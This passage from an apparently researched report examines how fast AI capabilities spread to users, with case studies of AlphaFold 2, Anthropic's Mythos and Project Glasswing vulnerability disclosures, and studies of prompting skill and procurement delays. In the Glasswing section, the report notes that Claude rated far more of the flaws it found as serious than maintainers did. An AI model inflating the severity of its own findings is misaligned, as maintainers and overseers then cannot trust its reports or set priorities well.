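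The records suggest several reasons for not using a capability, and a stronger model would affect them differently:

| Reason | Evidence | What a stronger model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to choose | Use of reasoning jumped with the router | A lot, if the model made the choice itself |
| The wait | OpenAI shortened thinking times | Little, unless it was also faster |
| The price of access | Free users can't use OpenAI's best reasoning models | Nothing, unless the company offered it for less |
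| No suitable task | Most people use AI to look things up | Little for look-ups, but it might make new tasks possible |
| Missing files, permissions or training | Lawyers inside and outside OpenAI use Codex very differently | Some of the training, but not the permissions |

The third row means that part of the apparent overhang is a lack of access. The Think button that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 made the smallest GPT-5.6 model think for longer but didn't give free users a larger model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that the small model was still better than the previous free default. Access still differs by plan. In October, free users moved to GPT-6 Luna, while Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's release notes.

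Neither view follows from the size of the overhang. Lawyers at OpenAI and lawyers elsewhere have the same model but different workplaces, so comparing them shows that the workplace matters a great deal. It can't show what would happen if the model got much better and the workplace stayed the same. The comparison between firms has the same limitation.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

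An AI company could settle much of this with an experiment. It would give a random half of its customers a stronger model with the same interface, speed and price, and offer training to a random half of each group. After a few months, it would count the tasks customers had given the model and kept the results of, which is a better measure of value than the number of tokens used.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the stronger model would raise use only slightly without training, and training would help about as much with either model. If current models are too hard to use, the stronger one would raise use even without training, especially among inexperienced people, and training would matter less. OpenAI already runs experiments on how long its models should think, so it could run this test.

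Records from ordinary releases could also help. If free users accept more reasoning now that GPT-6 can begin answering before it has finished thinking, the wait was a large part of what put them off. The Think button allows an even simpler comparison. Before the router, fewer than 1% of free users chose reasoning on a given day, and the button now gives them much the same choice with much better models. If the share pressing it is still about 1%, better reasoning has done little to make people seek it out.

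## Two AI systems developed internally and then released: AlphaFold 2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI released its reasoning models one after another, so its records can't show what happens when a large gain reaches users suddenly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, are closer to that case. With both systems, people who could act on the results themselves did so quickly. Where someone else had to act next, the work piled up or hasn't visibly started.

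### A sudden gain in predicting protein shapes

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape determines how a protein works. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In about fifty years, researchers had published roughly 130,000 unique structures, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins whose genetic sequence they knew.

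Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods for predicting protein shapes by computer in a regular competition called CASP. Google DeepMind did well in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, but biologists didn't consider it good enough to replace experiments. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy, which almost nobody in the field had expected.

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a free database of several hundred thousand predicted protein structures, which later grew to more than 200 million. Biologists could look up a prediction in the database without running the software.

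### Uptake in structural biology

More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, though looking up one structure is enough to count as a user. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that 218,000 articles incorporate elements of AlphaFold 2 into their methods. Many of these articles must have drawn on AlphaFold 2 indirectly, since Google DeepMind (2025) puts the number of papers citing AlphaFold at little more than 35,000.

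The use of AlphaFold in X-ray crystallography is a narrower but better measure of how fast biologists changed their work. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and calculate the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. The calculation is easier with a similar structure as a template. Unfamiliar proteins used to have no template, but an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as one. By the end of 2024, more than half of new crystallography structures without a similar solved protein used an AlphaFold prediction this way, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's study.

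AlphaFold 2 reached half of a well-defined group of uses within about three and a half years. A Bass curve with typical values for consumer products takes 6.6 years to reach half, though the comparison is loose. These biologists already had the crystals, the X-ray equipment and a step in their calculations that used a template.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson make a closer comparison, between AlphaFold 2 and other important advances in structural biology from the same period. They conclude that accurate AI tools can spread through science "as quickly as" advances built on more established methods. AlphaFold 2 has reached more researchers than the other advances, and its influence is still growing while theirs has levelled off. This is evidence that AlphaFold 2 is widely and lastingly used, but it doesn't show that its early spread was unusually fast.

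AlphaFold 2 hasn't replaced the experiments. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept publishing experimental structures at almost the same rate as before. They acknowledge that this may not be the best use of biologists' time, because experts may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, whereas Hill and Stein found almost no change in the field's total. Both can be right if the most productive laboratories adopted the tool fastest, and Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this bias, but some of the gain they found probably still reflects who adopted the tool, because an increase of nearly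 half among so many adopters should be visible in the field's total.

### Further along, in drug research

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold 2's effect on later research using about 570,000 well-documented proteins. Only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. Predictions added little for those proteins but provided the first structure for the rest. Hill and Stein could therefore compare how research on the two groups changed after July 2021.

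Basic research shifted towards the newly predicted proteins. The number of papers on topics such as their function and role in disease rose 16–25% relative to the other group, and more than 35% by 2024.

Early drug research showed no measurable shift after AlphaFold 2's release. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step is to test whether small molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database and found no increase over the next three years for proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 had newly predicted. The estimates are noisy, and drug companies don't publish much of this work, so they could have missed a modest increase.

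Hill and Stein's explanation is that basic research has to come first. A drug company can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein would help a patient, and chemists have no reason to start until somebody establishes that it would. Even then, Henderson (2026) points out in *AlphaFold in drug discovery* that a predicted structure may not be reliable enough for a chemist's decision, depending on the protein and the question.

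Ampudia Vicente and Richardson are more positive about AlphaFold 2's effect on applied work. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and they were also cited more often in patents. But a citation shows only that an applied researcher found a paper relevant. Hill and Stein's comparison is a better test of whether new structures led to new drug projects, though it would miss any help AlphaFold 2 gave to work on proteins that already had a structure.

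### Claude Mythos: fifty partners, then everyone

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their code before attackers had an equally capable model. In June Anthropic expanded the programme to 150 partners, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

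The public got a version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version for approved partners, but passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens a customer sent to Fable 5 and $50 for every million it wrote. That was double what Opus 4.8 cost, but less than half of what Mythos Preview did.

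Anthropic also began keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. Some companies had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing, but the new rule overrode those contracts for this model.

Customers could use Fable 5 on launch day through Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, and Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch it on overnight, before the vendor's customers had made any decision about it. Yet InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that within a day or so Microsoft had removed it from the models its own staff could choose, because storing data for 30 days broke the company's internal rules. Microsoft kept selling the model to others.

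Different terms might have solved Microsoft's problem, though a better model would not have. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026), the company has since let eligible customers use Fable without storage for a limited time while it introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data on infrastructure the customer controls.

A government ban and a shortage of computing power also limited access. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards. The shortage of computing power meant that Fable 5, like penicillin in 1944, was ready before it could be supplied widely. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic planned to charge subscribers separately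 for Fable 5 until it had the capacity to include it in ordinary subscriptions.

It's impossible to say how much Fable 5 contributed to the faster rise in AI use among American firms in mid-2026, because the suspension and several rival releases happened in the same months.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

The records of Project Glasswing are more informative because they cover the model's use from finding a flaw to fixing it. Besides supplying Mythos Preview to its partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code of these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them.

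By 22 May the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious (high or critical severity). Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The totals for flaws of every severity come from the company's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted in May and Anthropic (2026) updated in November:

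| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days it allowed before publishing a flaw, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because by mid-November some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

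Much of the backlog consists of suspected flaws that have not yet been reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the suspected flaws by November, and Anthropic says this human checking is the step that limits the pace. In October it launched a service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up and sends the findings directly to those maintainers (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). This shortens the security firms' backlog by having maintainers do the checking.

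### Three adopters

How quickly the flaws were fixed depended heavily on who owned the code. These figures all come from Anthropic's May update:

| Who | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser | Mythos Preview | Found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox |
| Companies scanning their own code | Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model | Fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks |
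| Open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports | Mainly Mythos Preview | Fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws; some asked Anthropic to slow down |

The companies with the weaker model fixed far more flaws than the maintainers who received reports from the stronger one. This is partly because the 2,100 fixes came from an unstated number of companies and may include many minor flaws. The main reason, which Anthropic gives, is that the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers and go through a formal reporting process.

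Firefox is also open source, so publishing the code doesn't explain slow repairs elsewhere. Mozilla has paid developers and looked for the flaws itself.

Mozilla's result is also the best evidence here that a stronger model can produce more real work. Two versions earlier, Mozilla had used Claude Opus 4.6 and found less than a tenth as many flaws, though it may also have searched harder the second time. The extra capability would have been of little use if Mozilla's developers had not been free to act on it.

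Anthropic appears to have had a similar experience with its own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An "issue" could be much less serious than an exploitable flaw, so the contrast with 629 open-source fixes is only suggestive.

Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, so the repair itself needn't be slow. That average is probably too low, because in May the program was only weeks old and a flaw that takes six months to fix couldn't yet have been counted.

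### Which count of fixes is right?

Anthropic publishes two counts of fixes, and they don't match. Its dashboard gives a total, while its ledger lists individual findings and marks some as fixed. Most of the findings are listed in coded form to avoid revealing the flaw.

| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |

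In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noticed the September mismatch and suspected careless record-keeping. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concluded from the ledger alone that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws since September. The dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period.

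The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade article, treats the 217 as the part of the 629 that also has the status "fixed" in the ledger. On that reading, the dashboard's count is broader, but this doesn't explain why the narrower count barely changed. Neither does Anthropic's practice of waiting 45 days after a fix before publishing details, because by November all 421 fixes were older than that.

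The most likely explanation is that the ledger is out of date. VulnCheck's own search found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although such a record doesn't prove that a fix exists. The dashboard total is therefore probably more accurate, though nobody outside Anthropic can check all of it. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the flaws reported to them (12% or 4%).

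Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead interprets the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as flaws that somebody else found while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Garrity's September article has better evidence that delay matters, since it shows that maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

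### How serious were the flaws?

Claude seems to overstate the severity of the flaws it reports. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By May, the outside security firms had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated as serious and confirmed 1,094 of them (62%) as both real and serious.

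By November, the firms had checked a sixth of the findings and confirmed that 94.2% of those were real, including some bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they didn't consider them vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. They judged six to be of low severity and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be submitted publicly because so many were arriving from all sources, according to KIberblick.

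In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's tenfold increase is some evidence against his first point, though the comparison is only with an older Anthropic model.

These doubts matter because a count of unfixed flaws doesn't distinguish maintainers who are slow to adopt AI from those who leave harmless bugs for later. But security firms had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws by May, and maintainers had fixed 75, so exaggeration can explain only part of the backlog.

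### Who controls the next step

Each system spread at very different speeds depending on whether its users could take the next step alone. Structural biologists could put an AlphaFold prediction straight into their own calculations, but drug chemists had to wait for biologists to work out what the newly predicted proteins do. Mozilla's developers could change their own code, but Anthropic had to wait for security firms and then maintainers.

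According to the Glasswing totals, maintainers received about 149 reports of flaws a week between 22 May and 2 November and fixed about 23 a week. The number of reported but unfixed flaws therefore grew by about 126 a week, from 1,499 to 4,458. A model that is better only at finding flaws would make this backlog grow faster, because it would increase the number of reports but not the number of fixes.

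The figures are rough because some reports are mistaken and need no fix. They also understate the imbalance, because Anthropic held back some reports for lack of capacity and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

A single-step release would make this kind of queue worse. Take an invented example in which a model can find 2,000 flaws in total and maintainers can fix 40 a week. If the company releases improvements gradually and the flaws come to light at 40 a week, maintainers keep up and fix the last one in week 50. If the company holds the model back and reports all 2,000 flaws in week 50, they finish in week 100. In general, for *N* flaws and a hold of *T* weeks, the last fix comes at

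max(*T*, *N*/*μ*) under gradual release, and *T* + *N*/*μ* under single-step release.

The difference arises because maintainers can't store up the weeks they spent with nothing to do.

This assumes that *μ* stays fixed, but it may not. Many serious flaws reported at once might attract money and helpers that a steady flow of reports would not, and models can write fixes as well as find flaws. Anthropic sends a proposed fix with its reports where it can, and offers maintainers free access to its models. From January 2027, it will also wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws, partly because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. The shorter deadline may pressure maintainers to deal with Anthropic's reports sooner, but it doesn't give them more hours to work. A released fix also protects users only once they install it.

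### How far each case falls short of a single-step release

AlphaFold 2 was a large jump that reached everyone at once, but it didn't combine several withheld generations. An earlier version had appeared in 2018, and biologists had about eight months between the competition results and the release to think about how to use it. It also does one well-defined job, and researchers already knew what protein structures were useful for. That wouldn't be true of every new ability in a general-purpose model.

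Claude Mythos's existence leaked in March, and Anthropic released it to the first partners in April and to the public in June. Meanwhile, Anthropic was selling other models that were also improving. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, at release, scored four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on an index that combines many tests. For most customers, Fable 5 was one step up from a model they could already buy, and it lacked the full cybersecurity skills that had made Mythos famous. Anthropic then went back to frequent releases, with Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November.

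As with penicillin and GPS, there is no comparison group for AlphaFold 2 or Mythos, so we can't tell whether how they were released affected how fast they spread. But Mythos was only about one step ahead of the models on sale, and it still found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. Releasing several generations of withheld gains at once could create a far larger backlog of unfixed flaws, unless those gains also sped up checking and fixing.

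## Experiments and user records on whether experience with earlier AI helps with later AI

In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the effect of skipping a version depends on how much know-how carries over to the next one, and the model takes that amount as given. Researchers have begun to look for this carry-over in real AI use, but only across the small steps between versions that companies have released.

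### Learning by using

Some knowledge about a technology comes only from using it. Nathan Rosenberg named this in his chapter *Learning by using* (1983). The standard example is the jet engine, whose maintenance costs rose at first but after ten years in service had typically fallen to 30% of their initial level. On Pratt & Whitney's JT3D engine, parts wore out too quickly because the lubricants couldn't withstand the heat, and nobody had foreseen this before airlines flew the engine, according to a passage from Rosenberg in the blog post *trail-blazers generally go bankrupt* (2022).

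In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) investigated why developers miss such faults. They studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built to help assemble circuit boards in its own factories. Of the 27 problems that arose in use, 22 surprised both the developers and the users. For example, one machine failed on yellow circuit boards because the factory happened to send the developers only green samples.

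In 15 of those 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed when the developers designed the machine. In the other seven, it appeared only after installation, mostly because people working with the machine found that they wanted something different from it. A company that withholds an AI model could catch more problems of the first kind by testing harder. It would miss many of the second kind, except where its own staff used the model as customers would. (Two machines from one firm say nothing about the proportions for AI.)

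Some of what users learn with one AI model may help with later models, and some may become obsolete. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of workplace training, defines skill with AI as writing precise prompts and checking the output. Checking claims against their sources and dividing a job into parts that a person can check will still be useful with a better model. But a phrase that happens to make one model reason more carefully may have no effect on its successor.

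### Half the gain from a better image model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the benefit of a better model depended on users changing their prompts. It analysed a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an OpenAI image model. Each person used one of three randomly assigned systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts first. Participants made at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

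People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by 0.0164 on a computer-generated similarity score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through both models:

| Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users' original results | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 (could be chance) | 0.0164 |

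The better model alone accounted for 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from changes in people's prompts, which were 24% longer and more descriptive. Those prompts barely improved DALL-E 2's results. Similarly, swept-back wings brought no gain in aircraft productivity until jet engines made planes fast enough to benefit from them, according to *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978).

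GPT-4's rewriting of prompts, which was meant to reduce how much users had to learn, removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage because it often added details or changed what the person meant.

The participants weren't experts and had no training. They adapted by trial and error, and half of them finished within 22 minutes. If adapting to a new model is always this quick, a single-step release would cause users little trouble. But each person used only one model, so nobody moved from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. The results show that people who kept their old prompts would miss half the gain, but not whether practice with the old model helps or hinders someone learning the new one.

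Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how skill and capability combine. If users put in as much effort as is worthwhile, the quality of their results is

1 − *k*/(*θs*)

where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* is the user's skill and *k* is the cost of effort. Take *k* = 0.1 and a model with *θ* = 0.5. A skilled user (*s* = 0.8) gets a quality of 0.75 and an unskilled one (*s* = 0.4) gets 0.50. If *θ* doubles to 1, they get 0.875 and 0.75, so the gap between them halves. The experiment agreed with this prediction, in that weaker performers gained more from the better model.

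Under this formula, a very large capability jump would make users' lack of practice matter less. But the formula assumes that users are as skilled with the new model as they were with the old one. If the jump doubled *θ* and halved *s*, the quality of their results wouldn't change.

### When prompting tricks go out of date

Both image models are now old, and later studies of language models disagree about how long prompting skills stay useful. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes a prompt that went from helpful to harmful. It told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade outside knowledge. These strict rules raised GPT-4o's score on 100 school maths problems to 97%, from 93% with a simple prompt. In one problem, a host needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests wouldn't come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o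 mistakenly reduced the number of bags a second time to allow for the absent guests, but the strict rules prevented this.

The same rules led GPT-5 to read problems too literally. It answered 94.00% of the 1,317 questions correctly with the rules and 96.36% with a simple request to think step by step, a difference of about 31 answers. This is one researcher's result on one test. The paper lists its GPT-5 as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model Khan tested.

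Other tricks become unnecessary without doing any harm. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models now do this unasked. The most accurate of the 36 models tested scored only 2.7 points higher with the trick than when asked for a direct answer, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer without reasoning. Reasoning in writing therefore still helps a great deal, but users no longer need to know to ask for it, so people who started using AI in 2026 are at no disadvantage for never having learned the trick.

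*GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) likewise credits the newer model, and argues that GPT-5 needs only simple instructions.

Sometimes an old prompt keeps working on a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither people nor software could write a prompt clearly better than the one tuned for Haiku. The test was limited, and more work might have found an improvement, but a firm in this position would not have needed to start again.

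### The same people before and after a new model

Users bring habits as well as prompts to a new model. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 people and a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. They separated how people phrased their requests from what they wanted done. Most users settled into a few ways of asking within three to five sessions, then kept to them even when their tasks varied.

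A new model seems to weaken these habits. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when the site added it. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were phrased very similarly, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's early requests differ from one another.

Zhu and colleagues tracked individuals, so the change can't come from a different kind of person using GPT-4. It might come from the passage of time, or from people trying the new model because they had a new kind of task. The study also measured only wording, so it doesn't show whether people who experiment more get better answers or are just finding out that their old phrasing no longer works.

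If new models prompt people to experiment, gradual release gives them several chances to drop a bad habit, instead of the one they would get from a single-step release. Whether that matters depends on how much they discover each time.

### What support agents remembered when the AI was down

The best evidence on skills that outlast an AI tool comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm whose AI assistant sometimes stopped working. The firm introduced the assistant mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies during online chats, which agents could use or ignore. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average.

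Software faults occasionally stopped the suggestions for minutes or hours. If the agents had only been copying the AI, they should have gone back to their old speed during these outages. Agents who had used the assistant for one month roughly returned to that speed, but those who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than before they had it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

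Outages were rare and may not have occurred at random, so the estimates are noisy. These agents had also mainly learned how to do customer support, such as which questions to ask a customer with a certain problem, rather than how to operate AI. Their knowledge of customer support would help them with any later AI system, because they could recognise a bad suggestion.

Agents did learn when to trust the tool. At first, those with more than a year in the job followed 30% of its suggestions, compared with 37% for the newest agents. After five months, the two groups followed them about equally often. The most skilled agents also came to rely on the tool more, though it barely made them faster and slightly lowered the quality of their work, so more experience with an AI tool doesn't always mean using it better.

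The agents who got the assistant later are a rare example of people who missed early versions. They gained about as much in their first month as the first users had in theirs. Missing the early versions did not visibly reduce their gains, although a better assistant might have made up for a slower start.

Agents benefited from the tool in the first month and only a little more afterwards, so each agent did not take long to learn it. Training still delayed the tool's introduction, because each agent first had to attend a three-hour session that only two employees of the AI company could teach.

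More recent work hasn't settled whether such learning lasts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment with support agents at Alibaba, found that customer ratings rose most for agents who had been rated lowest and fell for those rated highest. It leaves the effect on long-run learning to future research.

### Do long-standing users get better results?

Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index* compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The data covered one week in February, so both groups had the same models available, but the first group had started on earlier ones. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

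| Comparison | Long-standing users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Same narrow task | About 3 points |
| Same task, model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

Long-standing users were also more likely to refine an answer over several turns and less likely to hand over the whole task. This fits with people learning by using AI, but other explanations fit equally well. Early users differ from late ones, and may already have been more technical or better at explaining what they want when they signed up.

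People who get poor results also tend to leave, which can make longer-term users more successful on average even if nobody learns. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and that nobody improves. New users as a group succeed 70% of the time. If, after six months, all of the first half remain but half of the second have left, the remaining users succeed 73% of the time, three percentage points more than new users.

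Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Comparing people on the same task reduces the first, because long-standing users bring different work to Claude, but it can't remove differences in ability or show who has stopped using Claude. The comparison could also understate the value of experience, because some people counted as inexperienced may be new to Claude but have used ChatGPT for years. To separate learning from selection, researchers have to follow the same people over time or assign experience at random.

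In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without. On average, they took 19% longer with AI. Most of them used the code editor Cursor, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the one developer who had already spent more than 50 hours with it was 38% faster with AI.

Willison took the trial mainly as a sign that AI coding tools have a steep learning curve. A METR researcher replied that some earlier studies had found a speed-up among developers with similar or less experience with their tools. METR randomised which tasks allowed AI but not developers' prior practice, so the fast developer might have been fast for some other reason. Most of the 16 developers had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours before the trial. If inexperience with Cursor did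 slow them down, their practice with chatbots had not prepared them for a different kind of AI tool.

### Trials that assign access at random

Two 2026 experiments gave AI to randomly chosen people, then took it away to see what they had learned. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults did a business task with or without an AI assistant, then a second task without one. The assistant improved everyone's performance on the first task, and helped people with less education most. Heavy users did well on the first task however little effort they put in. On the second, heavy use of the assistant earlier was associated with much better results only among people who had also worked hard on the first task.

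In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and still scored higher a week later, though by a smaller margin. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

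Both experiments assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it. More motivated people may have chosen to work hard or ask for explanations, and might have remembered more anyway. The results still suggest that time spent with earlier models is a poor measure of what someone has learned. Someone who used every version to avoid thinking about the work could start using the newest one with little more relevant knowledge than a beginner.

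Another limitation is that these trials measure what people can do without AI, whereas the question for diffusion after a single-step release is how well they can use the new model. Answering that would take a trial in which only some people practise on an older model before everyone moves to the same new one, and none of these studies did that.

### A jump over several versions

None of these studies measures a jump the size of several withheld generations. The moves from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 and from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were each one step. Adding up the losses of know-how from single steps would be a mistake, because the loss may level off over a long jump.

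After a single-step release, people would still have what they learned from the versions already on sale. The support agents' knowledge of their own work would carry over to almost any system, and the habit of checking output probably would too. But nobody outside the company would have experience with the particular strengths and failures of the skipped versions. That could make it much harder to judge when to trust a system that works alone. It seems to matter less for prompting tricks, since the new model would probably make many of them pointless anyway.

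Some lasting skills might also need revising. People who have learned to give AI small, separate tasks may keep doing so with a model that could manage the whole project. As long as the results are acceptable, they have little reason to try anything else.

How quickly people adapt depends on how soon they see the results of each attempt. Jahani and colleagues' participants could make ten attempts in 22 minutes because an image appears within seconds. With an agent that spends a week on each project, ten consecutive attempts would take ten weeks, and a manager might not discover a bad decision until months later. If agents were released gradually, people could first practise with ones that worked for an hour, then a day, and make most of their mistakes on shorter jobs.

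## Surveys and official records on procurement, security review and data access

An employee who knows how to use a new model may still have to wait for permission to use it at work. A large organisation has to find the money, sign a contract, check the product's security, settle who is liable if it fails, decide what data it can access and set rules for staff. Most measurements of these delays come from hospitals and government agencies, which tend to be more cautious buyers than other organisations.

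### One purchase, from budget to first patient

In July 2023 England's public health service, the NHS, launched a £21 million programme to put AI that reads chest X-rays and scans into 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Twelve regional networks would choose the products. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025).

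The plan was to agree contracts by November 2023 and start using the AI in December. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, contracts came four, six and ten months late. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools.

Funding was available from the start, and suppliers had to pass national checks on safety regulation, data protection and cyber security before they could bid. The delays came from choosing suppliers and signing contracts. Each network had to assemble a panel of clinicians and technical staff, who then read between four and nine bids, and some panel members doubted that they could tell the products apart. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, which added several more weeks.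 A product that was obviously better than its rivals might have made the choice easier, but the panels would still have had to run the competition.

After the contract comes permission to use patients' data. Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, tracked one product that finds spinal fractures in CT scans as five NHS hospitals tried to introduce it. Oxford had used it since 2018 and gave the others its completed paperwork to copy. Counting from April 2022, when most of the hospitals signed up:

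| Hospital | Months to data-protection sign-off | Further months to first scan | Total | Types of form required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | – | 3 |
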